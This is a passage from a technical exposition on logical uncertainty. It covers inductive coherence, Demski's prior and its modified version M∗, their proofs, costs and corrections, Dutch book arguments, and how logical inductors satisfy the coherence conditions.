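The function s leaves 0, 1/2 and 1 unchanged and pushes other values away from 1/2, so 0.9 becomes 0.972 and 0.1 becomes 0.028. The new scheme, R, is therefore somewhat overconfident.

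R meets the contradiction condition, because s(x) tends to 0 when x does. It meets the convergence condition, because s is continuous and so maps convergent sequences to convergent sequences. It also handles pairs correctly, because expanding the brackets shows that s(1 − x) = 1 − s(x). If the probabilities of two rival sentences add up to 1 in the limit, they still do after s is applied.

Now let three sentences have limits a, b and c that add up to 1, and write q for ab + bc + ca. Then:

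- a² + b² + c² = 1 − 2q
- a³ + b³ + c³ = 1 − 3q + 3abc

Subtracting twice the second line from three times the first gives s(a) + s(b) + s(c) = 1 − 6abc. If all three limits are 1/3, s maps each to 7/27, and the sum is 7/9 instead of 1.

A and B from the first example of coherence give a concrete triple. B is the statement that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and A is the statement that Peano Arithmetic with B added is consistent. With Peano Arithmetic as T, exactly one of "A", "B and not A" and "not B" is true. The limits below are the invented weights from that example.

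| Sentence | Limit before the change | Limit after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.648 |
| B and not A | 0.3 | 0.216 |
| not B | 0.1 | 0.028 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 0.892 |

The constant sequences that repeat these sentences are efficiently computable, so the sum misses 1 by more than 0.1 at every late step.

This refutation works only if the original scheme gives all three sentences positive limits. The scheme Garrabrant and colleagues construct does, because it gives a positive limiting probability to every sentence that T doesn't refute.

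The fault appears only when all three limits are nonzero, because otherwise 6abc = 0 and the sum is correct. Triples that contain ⊥ therefore can't expose it. Neither can triples of constant sequences about halting programs, because each of those sentences has a limit of 0 or 1.

R also satisfies most of the theorems derived from the definition. It gives equivalent claims nearly equal diagonal probabilities. Its probabilities approach 1 for easily generated theorems and 0 for successive members of an infinite list of rival claims. But R is not additive. Since B is equivalent to "A, or B and not A", its probability should equal the probability of A plus that of "B and not A". R gives B a limit of 0.972, whereas its limits for the other two claims add up to 0.864. The condition on triples detects this failure, but a condition on pairs would not.

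### Demski's original scheme

Demski's 2012 scheme predates the criterion by three years. It builds random lists of sentences, using a time-limited search for contradictions. Its estimates approach coherent limits, but confirming that the scheme meets the criterion would also require checking the diagonals.

The scheme estimates probabilities by repeated sampling, so two runs can give different numbers. To treat it as an approximation scheme, let P_n(φ) be the chance that φ ends up on the list when the search covers proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols, with a rounding error that shrinks as n grows. The printed pseudocode also needs a small correction, because it stops when the last sentence drawn is φ or its negation, even if it has just rejected that sentence. A draw of ⊥ would therefore count in favour of ⊥. The comments in the code show that it should test whether φ is on the list.

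Demski considers theorems whose proofs are too long to find in the available time. The scheme treats such a theorem like an unprovable sentence and judges it by how well it fits the evidence, using whatever connections the search has found. This is reasonable for a limited reasoner, but it isn't enough for inductive coherence if a fast machine can list such theorems.

Let T be Peano Arithmetic, and let U be the claim that every G_n is true. U implies that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence and would have a short enough proof of some G_n. T can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove U, and "not U" is consistent with T.

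If a run draws U and accepts it, each G_n follows from U in a few lines. The search will then reject "not G_n", and G_n will get on the list. But the run may draw "not U" first, and then it must reject U. The forum post *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better than the Original* identifies this possibility as the obstacle to proving that the original scheme passes.

The chance of this doesn't shrink as n grows, since U is the same sentence at every step. In workshop notes, Hahn restates Demski's process with each sentence weighted by 2^(−length), so each extra symbol halves a sentence's chance of being drawn. "Not U" is one symbol longer than U, so if no earlier sentence settles U, "not U" is drawn before U with probability 1/3.

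If nothing else decided G_n on those runs, G_n would come up before its negation with probability 2/3, and P_n(G_n) would stay near 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 8/9. That would refute the scheme, but the calculation is only a guess at how it might fail. For large n, G_n is a long sentence, and a run will usually draw many shorter ones first. Some of them, such as "G_m is true for every m below a million", could settle G_n without U.

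The limited search also causes a problem when a list is contradictory but no short proof shows it. Adding φ may then produce a short proof of a contradiction, and so may adding "not φ". The procedure would reject both sentences, and the run would never reach a verdict on φ. Demski wrote that the choice of search technique matters little as long as it eventually finds every contradiction. According to Garrabrant, eventually finding every contradiction is enough for convergence to the right limits, but the proof of inductive coherence assumes more. The search must notice contradictions that follow by propositional logic alone. If it finds a contradiction when φ is added and also when "not φ" is added instead, it must find one in the list itself in the same amount of time.

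When Garrabrant asked on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum whether any scheme met the revised definition, Demski's original scheme was not known to meet it. The modified scheme, which draws programs instead of sentences, settled the question. A program that prints G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on makes only those separate claims. Since they are all theorems, no consistent list can contradict the program, even a list that contains "not U".

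Garrabrant dates the modification to 2014, before the forum posts that defined the criterion, so failure to meet that definition was probably not the original motive. The post comparing the two schemes describes their behavior as radically different, but it shows only that the proof for the modified scheme doesn't carry over to the original, which leaves open whether the original meets the criterion. One way to show that the original fails would be to find an efficiently computable sequence of theorems whose negations it accepts with probability above some fixed margin at infinitely many steps.

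## How to build an algorithm that meets the conditions

Garrabrant and colleagues call their modified version of Demski's scheme M∗. Demski's scheme draws random sentences, whereas M∗ draws random programs and treats all the sentences a program prints as a unit. The construction starts with an ideal process that no computer could carry out, then limits it to a finite amount of work for each step n.

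### The ideal process

The construction uses a universal Turing machine U, which can imitate any other Turing machine if its input starts with a description of that machine. U's input is an endless string of coin tosses. The first tosses will happen to describe some program, which can use the later tosses as its input. Whatever U prints counts as a list of sentences, possibly an endless one. A random string starts with a given k-bit program description with probability 2^(−k), so any given short program comes up more often than any given longer one.

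The process builds a list of sentences:

1. Start with the axioms of T.
2. Toss a fresh endless string and collect every sentence that U prints on it.
3. If those sentences are all consistent with the list and with each other, add all of them. Otherwise add none.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

No program can carry out step 3. *A Modification to the Demski Prior*, the forum post that introduced the construction, notes that the step would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts.

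As in Demski's original, the finished list E is a complete consistent extension of T with probability 1, because programs that print only φ and programs that print only "not φ" keep coming up until one of the two sentences is added to the list. The probability that φ is in E is therefore coherent, and it is the limit P_∞(φ) that M∗ has to approach.

If T doesn't refute φ, the limit P_∞(φ) is above zero. Suppose a program with a k-bit description prints φ and nothing else. The first string starts with that description with probability 2^(−k). When it does, φ gets on the list, so P_∞(φ) is at least 2^(−k).

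The same reasoning works for infinitely many sentences at once if one program prints them all. Peano Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms because its induction principle needs a separate axiom for each property that the language can express. Even if the process started with an empty list, it would accept all of these axioms with positive probability, because a single program that prints them all might come up first. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a later forum post, calls this the key advance over Demski's original.

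It is also the main natural example anyone has offered of what M∗ does better. An outside reviewer asked for such examples in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the funder compiled while deciding on a grant to MIRI. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) conceded that the paper lacked them and gave this one, adding that Demski's original assigns the axioms, taken together, probability zero. That can be right only if no single sentence implies all the axioms, but a single sentence can do so in Demski's language because it has extra predicate symbols.

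### The computation at step n

At step n, M∗ starts a list with the first n axioms of T and generates 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each. It runs U on each string for 2ⁿ steps. Longer strings would make no difference, because U can't read more than 2ⁿ bits in that time. M∗ then goes through the outputs in order and adds each one to the list as a whole if the enlarged list passes a consistency test based on proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols.

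P_n(φ) is the fraction of all possible sets of strings for which φ ends up on the list. Since there are finitely many sets, M∗ can go through them all and compute this fraction exactly, without using randomness.

M∗ starts again from the axioms at each step, so accepting a program's output by mistake does no lasting damage. If a program prints reasonable sentences for a million steps and then a contradiction, M∗ may accept the program's output at an early step and reject it later.

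### The consistency test

The obvious test would be to reject a list only if a short proof derives a contradiction from it. As the previous section described, a list may be contradictory without a short proof that shows it, and the search may then reject both φ and "not φ". M∗ avoids this by using two rules:

1. Reject a list if a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols derives a contradiction from it.
2. Suppose S is some or all of a list, and φ is a sentence of at most 2ⁿ symbols. If the rules reject both S with φ added and S with "not φ" added, reject the whole list.

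M∗ applies the second rule repeatedly until it produces no new rejections, and every list still standing passes. This ends after finitely many rounds, because there are finitely many sentences of at most 2ⁿ symbols. (The printed test is a procedure that calls itself, and it can do so on the same list forever. If S is the list without φ, then S with φ added is the list again. The two rules above avoid the loop.)

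The rules reject only contradictory lists, because if S contradicts both φ and "not φ", S contradicts itself. If they reject a list, they also reject any longer list that contains it.

For a small example, imagine a very weak proof search. It can combine X with "if X then Y" to get Y, and it notices when it has both a sentence and its negation, but it can do nothing else. Six programs propose one sentence each:

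| Sentence proposed | Short proofs only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| if A then B | accept | accept |
| if A then not B | accept | accept |
| if not A then B | accept | accept |
| if not A then not B | accept | reject |
| A | reject | reject |
| not A | reject | accept |

The four conditionals contradict each other, because B would have to be both true and false whether or not A is true. The weak search misses this because it starts with neither A nor "not A". It accepts all four conditionals and then has to reject both A and "not A". Under both rules, the fourth conditional fails, because the search refutes the four conditionals both with A added and with "not A" added. The remaining three are consistent with "not A", so "not A" goes on the list. Any real search would find this contradiction at once, but at step n a contradiction whose shortest proof is longer than 2ⁿ symbols causes the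 same problem.

In general, suppose one program proposes φ, a later one proposes "not φ", and the test rejects both. Let L be the list when the second program proposes "not φ".

- L with "not φ" added fails the test.
- L with φ added also fails, because L contains everything that was on the list when φ came up and failed.
- By the second rule, L itself fails.

But M∗ only ever keeps lists that pass, so this can't happen, and at least one of the two sentences gets on. They can't both get on, because a short proof derives a contradiction from them. (The printed proof appeals to the list as it stood when φ came up, but the contradiction requires that L pass.)

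*A Modification to the Demski Prior* had simply assumed a proof search with this property. Garrabrant and colleagues built it into the test.

### Why M∗ believes theorems it can't prove yet

The paper's sixth theorem is that M∗ is inductively coherent. Different steps can be compared by having them all draw on the same infinite sequence of infinitely long random bit strings. The ideal process uses the whole sequence, while step n uses the first 2ⁿ bits of the first 2ⁿ strings.

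For any fixed m, M∗ makes the same decisions about the first m strings as the ideal process does from some step onward. This holds because once the two agree on every string before a given one, they eventually agree on that string too. If the ideal process accepts the string's program, the resulting list is consistent, and M∗'s test never rejects a consistent list. If the ideal process rejects the program, a finite proof derives a contradiction from finitely many axioms and printed sentences. Once n is large enough to cover the proof, the axioms and the sentences, M∗ rejects the program too.

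The required n depends on the strings but is always finite. So for any small ε, there is a step by which M∗ and the ideal process agree about the first m strings with probability at least 1 − ε.

For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, some program prints the theorems in order. If the program's description is 20 bits long, the chance that none of the first 2²³ strings starts with that description is (1 − 2^(−20))^(2²³), or about 0.0003. The ideal process always accepts the program, because theorems of T can't contradict a consistent extension of T. M∗ therefore also accepts it from some step onward, with probability close to 1. The program prints φ_n in polynomial time, which is less than 2ⁿ steps for large enough n, so φ_n is then on the list at step n, and P_n(φ_n) tends to 1.

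M∗ never needs a proof of φ_n, and the shortest proof may be far longer than 2ⁿ symbols. M∗ accepts the program's whole output because it finds no reason to reject it.

As the previous section noted, the theorems are still added to the list even if it already contains the claim that the program prints something false. *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better than the Original* explains how such a list can be consistent. Some models of arithmetic contain the ordinary whole numbers and also "nonstandard" numbers larger than all of them. In such a model, the program prints its false sentence at a nonstandard time, after everything it actually prints.

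The paper's version of this argument contains an important mistake. It requires a step N by which M∗ has uncovered every contradiction among the first 2^N strings. For large N, this almost never holds, because those strings nearly always include a short program that runs for more than 2^N steps and then prints a contradiction. The number of strings has to stay fixed while n grows, as m does above.

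### A sentence and its negation

Let (φ_n) be any efficiently computable sequence, whether or not its members are theorems. If programs propose both φ_n and "not φ_n", the test guarantees that exactly one of them gets on the list. We still need to show that both proposals are likely to be among the 2ⁿ strings at step n.

For each n, one program can print only φ_n and another only "not φ_n". Each program's description consists of a fixed part, the same for every n, and the number n. It takes about 2 log₂ n bits to write n so that the machine can tell where it ends. If k bits are enough for the fixed part, a random string starts with each of the two descriptions with probability at least 2^(−k) n^(−2). This bound shrinks slowly as n grows, while the number of strings doubles at every step.

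The paper gives the chance that both descriptions appear as at least

1 − (1 − 2^(1−k) n^(−2))^(2ⁿ).

This formula is wrong. The term 2^(1−k) n^(−2) is the chance that a string starts with either one of the two descriptions, so the whole expression is a bound on the chance that at least one appears. The chance that a particular description is missing is at most (1 − 2^(−k) n^(−2))^(2ⁿ). The chance that one or the other is missing is at most twice that, so both appear with probability at least

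1 − 2(1 − 2^(−k) n^(−2))^(2ⁿ).

With k = 10, the two formulas give:

| Step n | Printed bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.25 | −0.73 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 0.845 |
| 22 | above 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

At step 15 the corrected formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative for a probability. If each description comes up with exactly the stated probability, the chance that both come up at step 15 is about 0.018, far below the printed 0.25. But the printed and corrected formulas both tend to 1, so it still follows that P_n(φ_n) + P_n(not φ_n) tends to 1.

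The contradiction condition is even easier to verify. A list that contains ⊥ fails the test as soon as the length limit allows the trivial proof that the list is inconsistent, so P_n(⊥) is exactly 0 from then on.

### Chains of implications

For the convergence condition, suppose T proves that each φ_n implies the next. Then in E, either every φ_n is false, or there is some k such that φ_n is false before position k and true from k onward.

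For each pattern, a fast program prints the sentences that the pattern makes true. If the pattern starts at position 3, for example, the program prints "not φ₁", "not φ₂", φ₃, φ₄ and so on. If E has this pattern, everything the program prints is in E, so the ideal process accepts the program when it comes up. M∗ eventually agrees with the ideal process about the early strings, so M∗ accepts the program too, with probability tending to 1.

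Among the runs in which E has the pattern "true from position k onward", the share that put φ_n on the list therefore tends to 1. Among the runs with the pattern "never true", the share that put "not φ_n" on the list tends to 1, so the share that put φ_n on it tends to 0. Finitely many patterns account for nearly all the probability, even if there are infinitely many in total, so we can add up the cases, and P_n(φ_n) tends to the total probability of every pattern except "never true".

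For example, if T is Peano Arithmetic and A and B are the sentences from the first section, then A implies B, so A, B, B, B, … is a chain. With the weights from that section, the chain first becomes true at position 1 with probability 0.6, at position 2 with probability 0.3, and never with probability 0.1, so its diagonal probabilities tend to 0.9.

*The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent*, the forum post with the earliest version of the proof, reaches the same limit, though it swaps the 0 and the 1 for the separate patterns. For a chain that repeats a single sentence φ, the limit is the probability that φ is in E, which confirms that P_n(φ) tends to P_∞(φ).

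### Triples

The partition condition follows from the results on theorems and negations. Let φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n be a partition of truth for every n. The statement "Exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true" is a theorem and quick to write down, so at late steps it is almost certainly on the list. For each of the three sentences, the list also almost certainly contains either the sentence or its negation, but not both.

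That leaves eight combinations. In five of them, either none of the sentences is true or more than one is, and a short argument in propositional logic shows that this contradicts the theorem. The argument grows in proportion to the length of the sentences, which is polynomial in n, so for large n it fits within the limit of 2ⁿ symbols and the test rejects the combination. The probability that the list contains exactly one of the three sentences therefore tends to 1, and so does P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(χ_n).

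The forum version of this step requires six programs, which propose the three sentences and their negations, to come up consecutively in a set order. The number of strings grows so much faster than the odds against such a run that the run becomes nearly certain too. The later proof only requires each program to come up somewhere among the strings.

### What a step costs

At step n, M∗ has to consider 2ⁿ strings of 2ⁿ bits, or 4ⁿ bits in all. An exact calculation goes through 2^(4ⁿ) cases:

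| Step n | Random bits | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | 256 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

At a billion cases a second, step 3 would take about 585 years, even if the consistency test took no time. At step 22, where the corrected bound first exceeds 0.999, a single case is about 18 trillion bits long.

One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers put the running time at double-exponential in n and complained that the paper doesn't discuss it. The running time may be even longer. The number of sentences with up to 2ⁿ symbols is already double-exponential, and the most direct way to apply the second rule of the test is to go through sets of such sentences, which adds another exponential. Averaging over a random sample of cases would avoid the 2^(4ⁿ), but would still require running the test. The reviewer also guessed that any inductively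 coherent scheme would be about as slow. No proof so far establishes this, since the programs d_n rule out only schemes whose every step runs in polynomial time.

Soares, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that they weren't looking for practical algorithms. The standard ideal methods of prediction, such as Solomonoff induction, which weighs every program that could have produced the data, aren't computable. Compared with those, Soares regarded a double-exponential algorithm as progress, mainly because it is computable. Soares also agreed that M∗ isn't particularly interesting in its own right, and pointed to the later work that led to the market-based algorithm.

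### How much the existence proof settles

M∗ shows that a program can meet all three conditions at once. This was not guaranteed, since the definition would be impossible to meet if it covered every computable sequence.

The proof is much less useful to someone who has to act on P_n(φ) at a particular step. Its guarantees hold only from some step onward, and the proof gives no way to calculate that step because it depends on how long the early programs take to print their contradictions. The reviewer who raised the running time also suspected that no program can decide whether P_n(φ) is within a given distance of its limit. The argument about the program d in the first section confirms this for a distance of 1/4.

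The proof also doesn't show that the limiting probabilities of independent sentences are reasonable. The same reviewer asked in what sense they measure anyone's uncertainty, and they depend heavily on the choice of U. Suppose T is Peano Arithmetic, and U prints "not B", the claim that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, on every string that doesn't start with seven zeros. On all other strings, U skips the seven zeros and behaves as an ordinary universal machine. U is still universal, so the whole proof applies. But the first string yields "not B" with probability 127/128, and "not B" is consistent with Peano Arithmetic, so it joins the list. The resulting scheme is inductively coherent and gives the consistency of Peano Arithmetic a limiting probability of at most 1/128.

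The reviewer also objected that such schemes have no obvious way to incorporate prior beliefs. Choosing U is one way, but it is clumsy, because changing U to favour one sentence also shifts the probabilities of every independent sentence connected with it.

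## From incoherent probabilities to losing bets

Inductive coherence consists of three separate conditions, whereas an older approach to probability derives all its rules from the single demand that an agent should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, used this demand to support the ordinary laws of probability. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues weakened it to suit a reasoner with limited computing time. The weaker criterion still implies inductive coherence.

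### The classical Dutch book

The argument treats probabilities as prices. If an agent gives A probability 0.3, it will buy or sell, for 0.30, a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose it also gives "not A" probability 0.5, and so will sell a ticket on "not A" for 0.50. A bettor buys both tickets for 0.80. Exactly one of them pays out, so the bettor collects 1 and the agent loses 0.20 whether or not A is true. If the two probabilities added up to 1.20, the bettor would instead sell both tickets to the agent for 1.20 and pay out 1.

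Bets like these make up a Dutch book. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) calls an agent's probabilities coherent if no series of bets at those probabilities loses in every possible state of the world. The usual laws of probability follow from this definition. For example, if A and B exclude each other, a ticket on "A or B" pays exactly what separate tickets on A and B pay together, so if the prices differ, a bettor can make a sure profit by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one.

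Conversely, if probabilities are coherent, no finite set of bets priced at them loses in every possible case. By Gaifman's theorem, coherent probabilities are a weighted mixture of possible cases, so each ticket's price equals its average payout over the mixture. Any finite set of bets at those prices therefore has an average gain of zero, which would be impossible if the bets lost in every case.

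### Why the argument demands knowledge of all logic

Suppose the agent sells tickets for 0.50 that pay 1 if prg outputs 0 on input 7, and prg does output 0. A bettor who has run the program buys a ticket and collects 1. The output is the same in every logically possible case, so the agent loses in all of them, and this one bet is a Dutch book. A bettor who has seen a coin land heads can also make money by buying a ticket on heads for 0.50, but that bet is not a Dutch book, because the bettor would have lost if the coin had landed tails.

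Eells points out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that the bettor needs only logical and mathematical skill, and no more empirical knowledge than the agent has. To be safe from every such bettor, the agent must know every logical fact. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, people have recognised this problem since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners.

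Garber found it absurd to treat ignorance of logical facts differently from ignorance of empirical facts. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

Garber also argued that the demand for logical omniscience distorts the theory of ordinary scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein supported general relativity with an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected in 1980 that the Bayesian account can't explain this kind of support. In that account, evidence supports a theory if learning it raises the theory's probability, and nobody can learn what they already know. Garber replied that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that the theory entails the irregularity. A logically omniscient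 agent can't make such a discovery, because it already knows every entailment.

One remedy is to allow incoherent probabilities for now and treat coherence as an ultimate goal. Garber noted that the theorems of probability would then apply only at the end of inquiry, which is the weakness of coherence in the limit. He thought one could learn to accept that, but rejected the remedy for other reasons, including that it gives little guidance on how to revise one's other beliefs after discovering an entailment.

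Garber's proposal, "local Bayesianism", requires omniscience about only part of logic. It treats a sentence like "the theory entails the irregularity" as a basic sentence with no internal structure, so an agent may be unsure of it. The agent must still be certain of every sentence that is true just because of how "and", "or" and "not" combine the basic ones. Eells objected that this requirement is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because some of these truths are so complicated that nobody would recognise them. It is too weak because the agent may still doubt "everything that is F is F", whose truth depends on the word "everything", which local Bayesianism does not analyse.

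Ian Hacking had tried a different weakening in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). As Eells explains it, Hacking replaced logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone who doesn't know it is false. The laws of probability then apply only to logical relations the agent knows about. In Hacking's narrow sense of knowledge, people can know p and "if p then q" without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. The Dutch book argument changes to match, since the bettor isn't allowed to know more than the agent about either logic or facts.

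Eells objected that this bettor is too weak. If an agent hasn't noticed that its probabilities are incoherent, the bettor hasn't noticed either and offers no bets. An agent therefore counts as rational as long as it doesn't know that it is incoherent, which is easier the less logic it knows. Eells concluded that the complexity of a logical fact should decide whether a rational agent has to recognise it, but left others to define the measure of complexity.

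Garrabrant and colleagues also limit complexity, but they apply the limit to the bettor, who must work out each day's bets in polynomial time. This limit isn't enough by itself, because some very fast program has the instruction to buy "prg outputs 0 on input 7" written into it. That program wins 0.50 without computing anything, and a similar one exists for any other theorem that the agent underprices. The criterion therefore rules out a sequence of probabilities only if some fast bettor could win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one.

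### Traders and their net worth

To state this precisely, we need a record of what has been proved so far. A deductive process is an algorithm that adds a finite batch of theorems to a list each day. For instance, the list on day n could contain every theorem of T with a proof of at most n symbols.

On day n, anyone can buy or sell shares in a sentence φ at a price equal to its probability, P_n(φ). A share is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. A trader is a rule that places an order each day to buy or sell shares in finitely many sentences. The size of the order may depend on current and past prices, but it must vary continuously with them, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between. A trader is efficiently computable if its rule for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

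Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of one day's trade involving Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.90 | buy 4 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 0.05 | sell 3 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 0.98 | sell 1 |

The order costs 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47. The value of the trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true, and the deductive process may not have settled that yet. The definition therefore considers every plausible world, meaning every way of labelling all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the day's list true. A plausible world may contradict T, as long as these rules and the day's list don't yet rule it out.

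Once "1 + 1 = 2" is on the list, the four shares are worth 4 and the three that the trader sold are worth nothing. The trader's plausible net worth, meaning its net worth in each plausible world, is then 4 − 2.47 = 1.53 where Goldbach's conjecture is false and 0.53 where it is true. If the list were still empty, "1 + 1 = 2" would be false and Goldbach's conjecture true in some plausible worlds, and the trader's net worth there would be −3 − 1 − 2.47 = −6.47.

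A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that *no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices*. A computable sequence of probabilities that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. It is a logical inductor over T if the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict T, as the list of theorems with short proofs does.

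Plausible worlds obey the same part of logic that Garber's agents had to know completely. Here that logic is used only to value a trader's holdings, and the prices may violate it on any given day.

### Why losses must stay bounded

If the definition of exploitation required only unlimited plausible gains, no reasonable prices could meet the criterion. Suppose the price of an independent sentence is always 0.50, and a trader buys one share every day. After a thousand days, the trader is 500 ahead in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true and 500 behind in those where it is false, and both figures keep growing without limit. The price is reasonable, and the lower bound keeps this trader from counting as an exploiter because its plausible losses are unlimited.

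The lower bound also disqualifies some traders who have found a real mistake. Suppose a new triple of sentences comes up each day, exactly one sentence in each triple is true, and the three prices always add up to 0.80. A trader who buys the whole triple pays 0.80 for something worth 1. But suppose the proof that exactly one sentence in the nth triple is true doesn't appear until day 2ⁿ, and until then nothing on the list rules out that all three are false.

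A trader that buys a triple every day accumulates them much faster than their proofs arrive. By day 16 it has paid 12.80 for sixteen triples, but proofs have arrived for only four of them, so its worst plausible net worth is 4 − 12.80 = −8.80. A second trader waits for the proof of its previous triple before buying another. Proofs for the triples from days 1, 2, 4 and 16 arrive on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so it trades on days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on.

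| Day | Worst plausible net worth, buying daily | Worst plausible net worth, waiting for proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 4 | −1.20 | −0.40 |
| 16 | −8.80 | −0.20 |
| 65,536 | −52,412.80 | 0.00 |

The daily trader's plausible losses have no limit, so it doesn't exploit these prices. The other trader exploits them because it gains 0.20 in each round and never has more than 0.80 at risk. Its waits between rounds are extremely long, with the next triple settled on day 2^65,536, but the definition sets no time limit on making money.

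A trader may be unable to predict when a proof will arrive. Each day, it can rerun the deductive process from the beginning for as long as its time limit allows. It will eventually find the proof, possibly long after the day the deductive process listed it, but the delay does no harm.

A trader can profit even if none of the sentences it bets on is ever proved. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, Peano Arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for 5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of proved sentences, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this forever.

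### Buying low and selling high

To show that a logical inductor has some property, we suppose that it lacks the property and describe a trader that would then exploit it. The traders below switch abruptly between buying and selling at a threshold, which the definition doesn't allow. The full proofs by Garrabrant and colleagues use traders that change their orders gradually.

The first property is that the price of every sentence φ converges. If it didn't, the price would be below some number, such as 0.40, on infinitely many days and above a larger number, such as 0.60, on infinitely many others. A trader could buy one share when the price is below 0.40, sell it when the price next rises above 0.60, and repeat. Each round earns more than 0.20. Since the trader never holds more than one share, it never has more than 0.40 at risk. It exploits the prices even if no one ever proves or refutes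 φ.

The limits P_∞(φ) are also coherent, because a trader could exploit them if they weren't. Suppose a theorem φ of T had a limit of 0.90. A trader could wait until φ was on the list and its price was close to 0.90, then buy a share every day. Each share would already be worth 1 in every plausible world, so the trader would gain about 0.10 a day without risk. Now suppose T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, but the limits of φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60. After the proof arrives and the prices settle, a trader can repeatedly sell one share each of φ and ψ and buy one share of "φ or ψ". The payoffs cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader keeps about 0.10 each time.

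### Prices on the diagonal

Coherence in the limit doesn't imply inductive coherence, which concerns the nth sentence of a sequence on day n. The link between the two is a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call affine coherence. It applies to packages of shares. Let A_n be the package for day n, with some number of shares in each of finitely many sentences. The number may be negative, as when a trader has sold shares. The sequence of packages must be efficiently computable, and the total number of shares bought or sold in a package must stay below some fixed bound. (The theorem also lets the numbers vary continuously with the prices.)

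Write P_m(A_n) for the price of package A_n on day m, and P_∞(A_n) for the limit of that price as m grows. In outline, the theorem makes two claims about any number b:

1. If A_n is worth at least b in every world consistent with T, then P_∞(A_n) is at least b.
2. If P_∞(A_n) is at least b for all large n, then for any margin ε, P_n(A_n) is above b − ε for all large n.

Both claims also hold with the inequalities reversed, where "above b − ε" becomes "below b + ε".

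The first claim holds because the limits are coherent. That means they are weighted averages over the worlds consistent with T, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value it includes.

For the second, let b = 0.9 and suppose that P_n(A_n) is below 0.7 on infinitely many days. A trader waits for a late day n with a price below 0.7 and buys the package. That package's price approaches a limit of at least 0.9, so it eventually rises above 0.8. The trader then sells and waits for the next underpriced package on the diagonal. The trader earns more than 0.10 each round. Since the trader holds only one package at a time and packages are bounded in size, its plausible losses are bounded.

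This trader buys A_n at its day-n price and sells it at a later day's price, without waiting for a proof. It therefore profits from any predictable gap between the reasoner's probability for A_n on day n and its eventual probability. The trader has to start after some day N, beyond which the limiting probability of every A_n is at least 0.9. There may be no way to compute N, but some trader has that number written into its program, and the criterion covers every efficiently computable trader.

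### The three conditions

We can now check the conditions of inductive coherence for an arbitrary logical inductor over T.

*Contradiction.* Let every package be one share of ⊥. It is worth 0 in every consistent world, so P_n(⊥) tends to 0.

Suppose (φ_n) is efficiently computable and T proves that each sentence implies the next. Then P_n(φ_n) converges. Coherent probabilities never decrease from a sentence to one it implies, so P_∞(φ₁) ≤ P_∞(φ₂) ≤ P_∞(φ₃) ≤ …. This sequence is bounded above by 1, so it has a limit p. Let the nth package be one share of φ_n. For any ε > 0, its limiting price is between p − ε and p from some n onward. By the second claim and its reverse, P_n(φ_n) eventually stays between p − 2ε and p + ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, P_n(φ_n) tends to p.

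Let (φ_n), (ψ_n) and (χ_n) be efficiently computable sequences of sentences such that, for each n, it is provable that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true. A package with one share of each is worth exactly 1 in every consistent world, so P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(χ_n) tends to 1.

Every logical inductor over T is therefore inductively coherent with respect to T. Garrabrant and colleagues state this in a footnote and leave the details to the reader.

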